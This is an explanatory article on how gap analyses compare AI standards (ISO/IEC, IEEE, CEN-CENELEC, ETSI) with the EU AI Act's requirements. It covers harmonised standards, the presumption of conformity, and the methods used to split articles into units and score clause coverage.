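# Gap analyses of AI standards against the law and frontier AI risks

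## Standards, legal requirements and what counts as a gap

A gap analysis of AI standards compares a set of standards with a law or a list of risks and reports what the standards leave out. Most use a law, chiefly the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Some use a list of risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, which may have capabilities that could cause severe harm.

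The comparison matters because the Act states what certain AI systems must achieve but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Where a standard is missing or weak, each company has to work out its own way to comply, and assessors have to judge different kinds of proof.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a written specification, agreed by a group of interested parties, of how to build something, test it, describe it, or run the organisation that makes it. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards are useful because they make results comparable. If two laboratories apply the same test method to the same product, they should get the same result, and a buyer or inspector can rely on it without repeating the work.

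The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international AI standards under the label ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which recurs in gap analyses, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has its own standards programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary frameworks, including its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework.

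EU law recognises three European standardisation organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, as the European Commission explains, and the committee can write its own standards or adopt international ones in full. ETSI, whose background is telecommunications, works separately. In January 2026 it released EN 304 223. *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes this standard as a baseline of 13 principles and requirements for securing AI models and systems, from design to end of life.

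Standards contain normative text, which states requirements that an assessor can check, and informative text, which explains, illustrates or advises. The verbs show the difference. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters apply these rules even to wording taken from the law. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a European standard on quality management reproduced in part in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses the Act's definition of an AI system but replaces "may" with "can", and a note gives the verb rules as the reason.

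The main clauses of the same draft set out what the provider "shall" do to run a quality management system. The draft's Annex A, on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, is informative, so a provider could conform to the standard without following the annex's procedures. Someone who counts Annex A as coverage of fundamental rights will therefore find more coverage than someone who counts only the "shall" clauses.

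### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act follows a method that the EU also uses for other product safety law. The legislator sets essential requirements, which specify the results to reach or the hazards to deal with, but not the technical solution. Harmonised standards then provide a solution. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three recognised standardisation organisations adopts at the Commission's request to support a Union law.

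The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. JTC 21's working groups draft the text, the national standards bodies comment on it in an enquiry and then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then checks the published text against the Act. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union, and only this citation gives the standard its legal effect.

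EN 18286:2026 is the first AI standard to go all the way from draft to citation. The draft went out for enquiry in October 2025, the formal vote closed in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the citation followed on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. For about eleven weeks, a company could buy and follow the standard without getting any legal presumption from it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, lists the other standards in the request as still under development in October 2026.

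The "EN" prefix alone does not give a standard legal effect under the Act. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard, but the Commission addressed its request under the Act to CEN and CENELEC. By late October 2026, the only standard the Commission had cited under the Act was EN 18286.

The legal benefit of a cited standard is the presumption of conformity. A provider (under the Act, whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider does not comply. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission went further, writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". It is safer to follow Bisconti and Galisai, who point out that the duty to comply remains and that the presumption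 shifts the burden of proof.

Following a standard is voluntary. The alternatives listed in the EN 18286 draft are other standards, the provider's own technical solution, and common specifications, which the Commission adopts as legal acts. Where the standards have a gap, providers must still comply with the law, but they have to devise and defend their own evidence of compliance.

A gap has greater consequences for some products. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keep this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

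Each cited standard has an annex that records which legal requirements the standard covers. It is known as the Z annex, and in EN 18286 it is Annex ZA. The annex pairs clauses of the standard with provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the pairing before the final votes. The EN 18286 draft labels Annex ZA informative but also calls it an integral part of the document. The informative label makes sense to a drafter because the annex doesn't require a provider to do anything. The annex still matters legally because, under the Act, the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai want the pairing to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague one weakens the presumption and raises the risk of litigation.

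A published gap analysis has no legal effect, though it may be laid out like a Z annex, with clauses in one column and articles in the other. Even the 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect an official position of the Commission.

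### The requirements and their dates

Most of the standards work concerns high-risk AI systems, whose uses the Act lists as able to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Analysts measure standards for such systems against these articles:

- Article 9, risk management: identify and reduce the system's foreseeable risks to people, and test that the measures work.
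- Article 10, data governance: train, validate and test the system on data that meet set quality criteria, with attention to bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: draw up a file that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it.
- Article 12, record-keeping: log events so that people can trace risky situations and monitor the system in operation.
- Article 13, transparency: give deployers, the organisations that use the system, the information they need to understand its outputs and limits.
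- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can supervise it and override it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each.
- Article 17, quality management: run an organisation-wide system of procedures that secures compliance with the rest.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, which do not match this list one to one. Three of the areas fall under Article 15, conformity assessment is a separate area, and technical documentation (Article 11) has no area of its own. An analyst who checks standards against the ten areas instead of the articles can therefore overlook Article 11.

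The texts are not fully consistent on whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. The European Commission's revised standardisation request ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, yet the only standard the Commission has cited, EN 18286, supports Article 17. The 2026 amendment is broader and calls for further standards for presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Section 3 includes Article 17. A provider who relies on EN 18286 should check its Annex ZA before assuming how far the presumption goes.

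All these articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software (Annex III of the Act). For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices (Annex I), they apply from 2 August 2028. The general date had been 2 August 2026, but it changed partly because standards were late.

The amendment also changed the legal requirements that standards are compared with, so older mappings may not match the current Act. It moved the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply to products only through sectoral law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which other regulated products may be exempt from some of the requirements where another law already gives equal protection.

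Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties. Article 53 covers documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties in all three articles have applied since 2 August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them and had pointed providers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

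The two regimes overlap when someone builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. The system has to meet Articles 9 to 15 like any other high-risk system, and the JRC expects the requested standards to work for it.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap is a requirement or a risk that no standard in the comparison covers well enough. Whether an analysis finds one depends on which requirements or risks it considers, which documents it includes, and how much coverage it treats as enough. Coverage has both breadth, the number of elements of the requirement that the standard addresses, and depth, how precisely it specifies what to do and how to check it. Even a standard that covers a requirement well gives no presumption of conformity unless it is cited in the Official Journal.

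The plainest kind of gap is the absence of any standard. When the JRC wrote its brief in 2024, international standards did not address many modern AI systems, including those built on generative AI. The duties for general-purpose models are an even clearer example if the comparison counts only harmonised standards.

In other cases a standard exists but contains only guidance. The JRC found that work on attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns), consisted mostly of guidance. A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, however good it is. Such findings can quickly go out of date. ETSI's EN 304 223 now sets requirements that deal with data poisoning, so the 2024 gap has narrowed if an analyst counts all European standards, but much less if the analyst counts only those the Commission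 has cited.

A standard can also contain firm requirements but serve a different goal from the law's, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the usual example. The Commission holds that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. More broadly, the JRC says that ISO/IEC standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom the AI affects. If a bank's credit model wrongly refuses a few hundred applicants, the loss may be tolerable for the bank, but the applicants may be unable to buy a home. This gap is easy to miss in a table because the two approaches can share nearly all their clause headings. Even so, the JRC thought that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were worth referencing in a new European standard.

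Finally, a standard can have the right subject and goal but cover too little ground or give too little detail. By 2024, ISO/IEC standards had begun to cover some robustness techniques for certain types of AI system, but Article 15 applies to every high-risk system. For conformity assessment, the existing ISO toolbox offers generic principles, and a new standard would have to spell out how to apply them to AI.

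Thinness is the hardest of these to judge fairly. The JRC doubts that a standard could set a minimum accuracy for every high-risk system, and Bisconti and Galisai argue that tolerable error depends on the sector, since a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. An analyst who treats every missing number as thinness will report gaps that no general standard could close. But an analyst can fairly expect a general standard to give a clear procedure for choosing the metric and the threshold and for showing that they are adequate.

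It is useful to distinguish these cases because they need different remedies. If a standard is missing, a new standards project is needed. Advice needs to be rewritten as requirements that an assessor can check, and a thin standard needs more detail. Adding clauses will not fix a standard with the wrong goal, because its definition of risk affects everything built on it. The European Commission says it requested a separate quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the Act.

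### Published analyses

Analyses of the Act come mainly from public bodies. The JRC's 2024 brief builds on its earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, by ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, covers security. Academic groups and safety organisations have more often studied catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. They compare the risk management documents of ISO/IEC and NIST with those risks, or with frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' policies on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The table lists the public bodies' analyses by date.

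| Year | Analysis | What it compares | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | JRC, work plan analysis | Standards in the preliminary European work plan, with the Act as then proposed | The Commission and standards writers |
| 2023 | ENISA, cybersecurity report | Existing and planned standards on the security of AI, with the draft Act | EU policymakers and standards bodies |
| 2024 | JRC, policy brief | Existing and ongoing ISO/IEC work, with the final text of the Act and the standardisation request | The drafters in JTC 21 |

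## Choosing the standards and dividing the law into requirements

A gap analysis starts with two lists, one of the standards to examine and one of the legal requirements, divided into parts small enough to check. The choices made in drawing up these lists determine much of the result. *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), the first large study of the AI Act, illustrates most of these choices. It was carried out for the JRC in the year the Commission proposed the law.

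### From 140 documents to a shortlist

The two researchers began by searching the catalogues and roadmaps of the standards bodies, reading earlier surveys and consulting experts. This gave them nearly 140 documents, some of which concerned AI only indirectly, such as standards on big data. Someone starting today can also draw on the open database of specifications that accompanies AI Standards Hub's *Report of TWG AI* (2024). Any search can miss standards, and in a mapping of the Act to its own work, ETSI (2025) warns that it may have overlooked some. An analyst should therefore publish the full list of documents so that readers can point out what is missing.

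Nativi and De Nigris then kept about 90 documents that dealt with risks from AI, applied across sectors, and gave practical guidance instead of only defining terms. They included only standards that an organisation would implement directly, not the further standards these cite. This saves a great deal of reading, but it can make a standard look less detailed than it is if the detail is in a document it cites.

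For these 90 standards, Nativi and De Nigris worked mainly from abstracts and metadata (title, status, type of document). They produced a table placing each standard under one or more of eight requirements. Where experts disagreed about a placement, the table included all their views. They warned that such a table can't show which part of a requirement a standard addresses, or how fully.

So they read a smaller group of 22 documents in full, 16 from ISO/IEC and six from ETSI. They chose these partly because the documents looked promising and partly because they could get the text. A program searched each document for keywords tied to each requirement, and experts then checked the matching passages in context.

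Reading the full texts changed which requirements the standards appeared to cover. The table built from abstracts listed no ISO/IEC standard under human oversight, but three of the ISO/IEC documents got the highest possible score for it once experts had read them. ISO/IEC 24372, an overview of computational approaches to AI, appeared in the first table under documentation and transparency, but then scored zero on all eight requirements.

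The scoring was simple. Nativi and De Nigris divided the eight requirements into 24 units. A unit counted 1 if the standard contained matching text and 0 if it didn't, and the score for a requirement was the share of its units that matched:

score = matched units ÷ all units of the requirement

This formula can't produce the scores of 0.25 published for some requirements with two units, so the experts apparently gave half marks in some cases. A standard's overall score was its average over the requirements where it scored above zero. This was meant to avoid penalising specialised standards, but it produces some odd rankings. An ETSI report on the role of hardware in AI security matched one of two units of a single requirement and got 0.5 overall. ISO/IEC 24668, on managing big data analytics, contributed to seven of the eight requirements and got 0.30.

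A second index measured suitability by combining the overall score with the document's type, its maturity, how generally it applies, and whether it comes with a way to check compliance. Nine standards stood out on each index, and the six that stood out on both formed the shortlist: ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring classifier performance, 5338 on the life cycle of AI systems, 23894 on risk management, 24027 on bias, 38507 on governance, and 42001 on management systems.

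Three units matched none of the 22 documents. They concerned data practices for AI systems built without training a model, the rule that a product should have only one technical documentation file, and children's access to the system. Not every uncovered unit needs a standard. Nativi and De Nigris doubted that the documentation rule did, because an annex to the proposal already specified what the file must contain.

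There may have been a fourth gap, because the model has 24 units but the table of results has only 23 columns. The missing unit concerns feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they reach the market, where a system's own outputs can distort its later training. The results therefore don't show whether any standard covered it.

### How inclusion rules change the number of gaps

The 2021 shortlist mixes documents of different types and maturity, which a stricter analyst would separate. ISO/IEC 24027 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, which had the highest overall score (0.79), was still a draft and was not published until 2023. Type and maturity affected a document's suitability ranking but not the list of gaps, which depended only on whether some matching text existed.

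JTC 21's Strategic Advisory Group, which helped to plan the European standards, later used stricter rules for selecting documents. It left out both documents without normative content, such as technical reports, and early drafts that might not mature before the law took effect. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group found additional gaps as a result, but does not give the number.

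The 2021 results suggest how large the effect can be. Of the 22 documents, 11 were reports, which contain no requirements (five ISO/IEC technical reports and six ETSI group reports). Of the other 11, only ISO/IEC 20547-3, on the architecture of big data systems, had been published by 2021, and it matched one unit. If the study had excluded reports and unpublished standards, it would have found 22 gaps among the 23 units in its table instead of three, even with the same reading of every text. The advisory group's rule was milder, since it excluded drafts only if they were at an early stage.

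The right rule depends on who will use the analysis. A company preparing for December 2027 needs standards that will exist by then and that contain requirements. A drafter in JTC 21 can borrow good text from a report or an unfinished draft, so a broader list is more useful. For example, JTC 21 plans a technical report that describes how the harmonised standards fit together. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, this report contains neither requirements nor guidance and will give no presumption of conformity. It therefore can't close a gap, though providers may well find it helpful.

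The rule about drafts is the most awkward to apply because it requires a forecast. For one of their two suitability rankings, Nativi and De Nigris gave maturity little weight, reasoning that the law would probably not be adopted before 2023 and that a standard takes about three years to write. The 2026 amendment later postponed the high-risk requirements, so a draft due in early 2027, which would have been too late under the original dates, is now in time. An analysis that excludes late standards should state the deadline it used.

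Reporting published and planned standards separately is better still, because readers can then see what exists and what is only promised. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) came close to this. It found that the international standards JTC 21 was then considering only partly covered the requirements, and noted that planned European standards were meant to address many of the remaining gaps.

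### Dividing an article into units

An article of the Act usually contains several duties, and a standard may meet only some of them, so the analyst has to divide each article into separate requirements. Searching for words won't identify these requirements. ETSI, for example, found 109 occurrences of "standard" in the Act and could dismiss many of them immediately.

A workable requirement contains one duty, and two readers should be able to settle whether a standard covers it by pointing to a clause. It helps to keep the law's wording next to the paraphrase, with the paragraph number and the version of the law. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) also suggests sorting requirements by how an assessor would verify them (by checking controls or by testing) and by what the assessor would examine (data, model, processes or final product). This shows the analyst what to look for in a standard.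 Most of Article 9 concerns processes, so a standard should set out a procedure. But Article 9(8) requires tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, so a procedure without a test method would be weak coverage of that paragraph.

Units can also be too coarse. In the 2021 model, one unit for risk management combined identifying risks, evaluating risks from foreseeable misuse, and evaluating other possible risks. Any matching text earned the full mark, so a standard that covered identifying risks could earn it without covering misuse.

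### Article 9(2) worked through

Article 9(2) sets out the four steps of risk management for a high-risk AI system. The table divides the paragraph into those steps, using the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the 2026 amendments. The standard in the last column is invented for illustration.

| Step | What the provider must do | What to look for in a standard | Invented standard |
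|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended | A required procedure that covers all three kinds of risk | Covered |
| (b) | Estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse | A required evaluation for both situations | Covered |
| (c) | Evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system is on the market | A required link from market monitoring back to risk evaluation | Covered |
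| (d) | Adopt appropriate, targeted measures against the risks identified in (a) | A duty to choose and carry out measures | Missing |

The invented standard covers three of the four units, so an analyst who counts units reports 75% coverage, and one who gives a single verdict per article reports "partial". An analyst who treats certain steps as essential reports "not covered", because the standard omits step (d), which the other steps exist to support. Without that step, a provider could meet the standard in full by producing a thorough list of risks and still sell the system unchanged.

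All three verdicts are defensible, but they would lead readers to different conclusions about how much work remains. The percentage also doesn't show which step is missing. If the standard had left out (c) instead of (d), the figure would still be 75%, even though the provider would at least have dealt with the risks known at launch. Analysts should name the missing step beside any score and state in advance which steps they consider essential.

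The percentage also depends on how the analyst divides the law. Suppose the analyst splits (a) into health, safety and fundamental rights, and (b) into intended use and misuse. The invented standard now covers six of seven units, and its score rises to 86%. Or suppose the analyst keeps the four steps but adds the opening words of Article 9(2), which require a continuous process with regular review over the system's whole life. If the standard doesn't require that, it covers three of five units, or 60%. Finer units are more informative, particularly for fundamental rights, which a standard written for product safety may neglect. But the analyst should choose the units before reading the standards. Otherwise, the analyst can too easily choose a division that makes a favoured standard look good.

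Step (d) must also be read with Article 9(5), which requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable. This must be achieved by removing or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, controlling those that cannot be eliminated, and giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A standard that only required a warning in the manual might satisfy a loose reading of (d) but would fall well short of paragraph 5. The unit for (d) should therefore refer to that paragraph.

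### Faults that show in the finished report

The easiest fault to spot is an outdated legal text. The 2021 study mapped standards to the Commission's proposal, and ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* also used a draft of the Act. Such mappings often contain wording that has since changed. The 2021 study refers to information and training for "users", where Article 9 now refers to "deployers". Sometimes the duty itself has changed. The 2021 unit on children concerns whether they can access the system, but Article 9(9) now requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Software that allocates school places can affect children even if no child ever uses it. Repeating the study would require a new unit and probably new keywords, since the old list for risk management includes "child" but not "vulnerable".

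Mappings to the 2024 text are less outdated. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the 2026 amendment as keeping the Act's risk-based approach and mainly adjusting deadlines. The article numbers in these mappings still need checking, since the amendment moved some provisions.

Standards also change. By 2025 ETSI had replaced four of the six documents that Nativi and De Nigris read in full. One of them, a report on the vocabulary of AI threats, had become a technical specification, so even a rule that selects documents by type would now treat it differently. If a report cites a standard without its edition or draft date, readers can't tell which text the analyst saw. Soler Garrido and colleagues avoided this in their review of IEEE standards by listing each document's date and, for drafts, the draft number.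 Outsiders can often read European drafts at least during the public consultation that national standards bodies run on each one, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's slides *Standards in support of AI Act*.

Paywalls and confidential drafts do more damage, because a standard the analyst could not read may look like one that does not exist. Nativi and De Nigris had no full IEEE texts in 2021, and they found only two documents of any use on record-keeping. IEEE later shared its texts with the JRC, most of them unfinished or not public. One, a draft on the transparency of autonomous systems, had valuable content on record-keeping and relevant content on human oversight. The 2021 table of abstracts had not listed it under human oversight. When one organisation's standards are missing from a report's detailed results, the reader should find out whether the analyst read them and found nothing, or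 never had them.

Copyright can also keep the evidence out of the published report. Nativi and De Nigris matched passages of each standard to the units but withheld the full matching tables for intellectual property reasons. The published crosses show that a match exists but not where it is in the standard. An analyst who cannot publish the passages can still give their clause numbers, so that anyone with a copy of the standard can check the match.

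Counting titles instead of clauses is harder to notice, because a long list of standards looks like good coverage. In the 2021 summary, data governance has the longest list of any requirement, with 14 documents rated high or very high. None of them scored above 0.5, because all 14 missed the same unit, the one on systems built without training a model. Adding another standard of the same kind would not have closed that gap.

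## Matching clauses to requirements and scoring coverage

After listing the standards and legal requirements, an analyst finds the clauses that address each requirement and judges how well they do so. The JRC's 2023 report on eight IEEE documents, by Soler Garrido and colleagues, is a good example because it explains its method and gives reasons for its scores. But the scores are easy to misread, since each combines two judgements in a single number.

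### How the JRC reviewed eight IEEE documents

The eight documents were five standards, some of them still drafts, and three sets of certification criteria, which tell an assessor what evidence to look for. The reviewers came from among the report's ten authors, all specialists in trustworthy AI. Two of them read each document independently and filled in the same questionnaire, which began with six general criteria:

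- AI coverage: does the document deal with AI, and with which kinds?
- Domain generality: does it apply to every high-risk use in the Act?
- Maturity and level of detail: could a provider work from it?
- Compliance management: how easily can a provider show that it follows the document, and an assessor check this?
- Gaps and complementarities: which requirements, risks or stages of the system's life does it leave out?
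- Fit with the standardisation landscape: does it fill a gap that other standards leave?

Following the questionnaire, the reviewers then went through the relevant articles of the proposed Act paragraph by paragraph. For each paragraph, they noted which clauses of the document addressed it, estimated how much of it those clauses covered, and commented on the technical depth.

The two reviewers then met, reached a consensus and drew up a joint form. They gave each general criterion a colour: green for a strong match with the Act's needs, orange for a partial match, and red for a misalignment that would need fixing before Europe adopted the document. They also gave each relevant article a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the document covers the whole article at the best level of detail. The score approximates breadth times depth, but the reviewers settled it by discussion, not by formula.

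Having two reviewers read separately first is worth the extra work, because each may find clauses the other missed. But the report publishes only the agreed forms, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed before they met.

### What the scores show

The table gives all the scores. A dash means the reviewers gave the document no score on that article, rather than a zero, usually because the document had little relevant content.

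| Document | Risk management (Art. 9) | Data (Art. 10) | Record-keeping (Art. 12) | Transparency (Art. 13) | Human oversight (Art. 14) | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Quality management (Art. 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| P7001 draft, transparency | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003 draft, bias | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
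| IEEE 7010, human well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| P2841, deep learning evaluation | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Accountability criteria | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transparency criteria | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Bias criteria | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no column because none of the forms scores it.

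IEEE 7000 describes a process for turning ethical values into product requirements that a team can trace and test. It scored 0.56 for risk management because it has clauses on consulting stakeholders, considering the system's intended purpose and dealing with the risks identified. The process mainly covers early design and development, whereas Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The standard also leaves the choice of values largely to the company. It gives legal requirements priority, but the reviewers thought an assessor would still have to check whether the chosen values matched the risks in the Act.

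The data score of 0.25 is based on passages in the informative sections of IEEE 7000 that treat data quality as one way to control risk. An analyst who counts only "shall" clauses would give a lower score, possibly zero.

The P7001 draft defines testable levels of transparency for different groups of people, including lay users, domain experts and incident investigators. It scores 0.75 for record-keeping, the highest score in the report. The draft covers which inputs, outputs and decisions to log, and calls for timestamps and standard formats. It scores only 0.22 for transparency because Article 13 lists specific items that the instructions for use must contain, and the draft covers only some of them. On human oversight, the draft helps people understand and monitor a system but gives much less detail on how they can intervene in its operation.

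In other places P7001 goes further than the Act. Its highest levels require explanations of individual decisions that existing techniques may not be able to provide reliably. The score doesn't reflect these extra requirements, although they matter to a provider deciding whether to adopt the standard.

The P7003 draft deals with unwanted bias, including its sources in data, ways to reduce it and the choice of test scenarios. The reviewers wanted more help with deciding which biases are justified, choosing metrics and thresholds, and deciding whether a system is fit to go ahead. Some sections were unfinished. P7003 scored 0.56 for risk management, the same as IEEE 7000, but it covers the system's whole life cycle and considers only risks from bias. It scored this high because its process matches many of the steps in Article 9. The score would be much lower if it also reflected how many kinds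 of risk the standard covers.

The reviewers singled out these three standards as the most valuable, but adding up each row of the table gives a different ranking. The accountability criteria have the highest total, 2.19, while IEEE 7000 has 1.14, less than any of the three sets of certification criteria. The certification criteria touch on most of the articles but treat them in less depth. Bias matters to nearly every requirement but has no article of its own, so a very useful bias standard can have modest scores throughout. Soler Garrido and colleagues therefore advise readers not to rely on the scores alone.

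All three standards have changed since the review. ISO and IEC were already adopting IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The scores for P7001 and P7003 describe old drafts, which IEEE has since finished as IEEE 7001-2021 and IEEE 7003-2024. None of the three gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists a standard that the Commission requested for Articles 12 to 14, the articles on which the JRC scored P7001. A provider choosing a standard for logging, transparency and oversight should compare IEEE 7001-2021 with the requested standard.

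### What a single score can hide

It helps to see where the product of breadth and depth comes from. Suppose an analyst divides an article into n units of equal weight and gives each a depth between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully specified). If the standard addresses k of the units:

breadth = k ÷ n

depth = sum of the depths ÷ k

breadth × depth = sum of the depths ÷ n

The score is the average depth over all the units, with missing units counted as zero, so very different standards can have the same score.

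A standard could score 0.56 by covering 80% of an article at a depth of 0.7, or by covering the entire article at a depth of 0.56. The first standard needs new clauses for the missing fifth of the article, while the second needs more detail throughout. A provider using the first standard might also get no help with one of its duties.

The JRC reviewers may have calculated their scores by multiplying two factors, each set at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This is an inference, since the report doesn't mention such a scale, but 31 of the 36 published scores match a product of this kind after rounding. If it is right, the JRC's 0.56 stands for 0.75 × 0.75, and moving one factor by one step would change the score to 0.75 or 0.38. The difference between a 0.56 and a 0.60 would then mean very little. A score of 0.38 would be ambiguous because it could mean covering half the article in good detail or three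 quarters of it in moderate detail. Analysts can avoid this guesswork by publishing the two factors separately.

### Combining the scores of two standards

A provider can use more than one standard, so it is natural to ask how much of an article two of them cover together. Suppose first that scores are simply shares of the article. Two standards at 0.56 might cover exactly the same parts, in which case the total stays at 0.56. Or they might overlap as little as possible. Since 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12, they must share at least 0.12, and together they could cover the whole article. In general, for scores a and b:

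larger of a and b ≤ combined coverage ≤ smaller of a + b and 1

These limits are most useful when the two scores add up to less than 1. On data governance, IEEE 7000 scores 0.25 and P7003 scores 0.60, so together they would cover between 60% and 85% of Article 10. At least 15% of the article would remain uncovered.

Both standards score 0.56 on risk management, so the limits are of almost no use and the analyst has to look at the content. IEEE 7000 covers many kinds of ethical risk, but mostly in early design. P7003 covers the whole life of the system, but only for bias. A safety fault in traffic-control software that shows up only after a road layout changes could fall outside both standards, because it has nothing to do with bias and appears long after the design stage.

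However, the scores also include depth, so they aren't really shares. Two vague clauses about the same duty don't add up to one precise clause. A safer method is to take the better treatment of each unit. The next table does this for the four steps of Article 9(2), using three invented standards that all score 0.56.

| Step of Article 9(2) | A | B | C | Better of A and B | Better of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
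| (a) Identify and analyse risks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) Evaluate risks in use and misuse | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (c) Evaluate risks that emerge on the market | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (d) Adopt measures | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Score | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Standards A and B together address all four steps and score 0.81. A and C together score 0.63 and still leave out the duty to adopt measures. Neither result follows from the three original scores.

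Taking the better of the two standards' treatments may slightly understate their combined coverage, because each clause can supply a detail that the other lacks. It can also overstate the coverage if the standards don't work together. For example, IEEE and ISO/IEC use different terms for the kinds of bias that a provider should remove, and the JRC thought that combining their documents would require aligning the terminology.

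The JRC compared standards with one another in words rather than by combining scores. A different set of experts compared the most relevant IEEE documents with related ISO/IEC work. They found that IEEE 7000, which focuses on product design, complemented ISO/IEC 23894, which gives organisations mostly informative guidance on managing AI risk. But neither adequately covered how to choose tests and metrics, how to treat and communicate the remaining risks, or how the Act's requirements affect one another.

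The experts made a similar comparison for explanations of AI decisions. P7001 defined the level of transparency to reach, while a draft ISO/IEC specification, TS 6254, listed methods that might achieve it. The draft didn't discuss how mature the methods were, although it acknowledged that some explanations may not reflect how the system reached its decision. Neither document had much on how a person could take control of the system. Combined scores would not have revealed these findings, which a drafter can act on.

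### Crosswalk tables

Many comparisons don't score coverage. A crosswalk, for instance, only pairs the clauses of one document with those of another. NIST publishes crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other documents, including ISO/IEC standards and the Act. Crosswalks are quick to read and help a company that already follows one framework find where another deals with the same subject. But the paired clauses may have only their subject in common.

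An analyst can make a crosswalk more informative by stating how each pair of clauses is related. Librarians have long done this when matching subject terms across catalogues. *Cross-concordances* (2008) describes manual mappings that label a pair of terms as equivalent, broader, narrower or associated, and that record when a term has no match. The "no match" label is especially valuable in a gap analysis, because a blank cell could also mean that nobody looked for a match.

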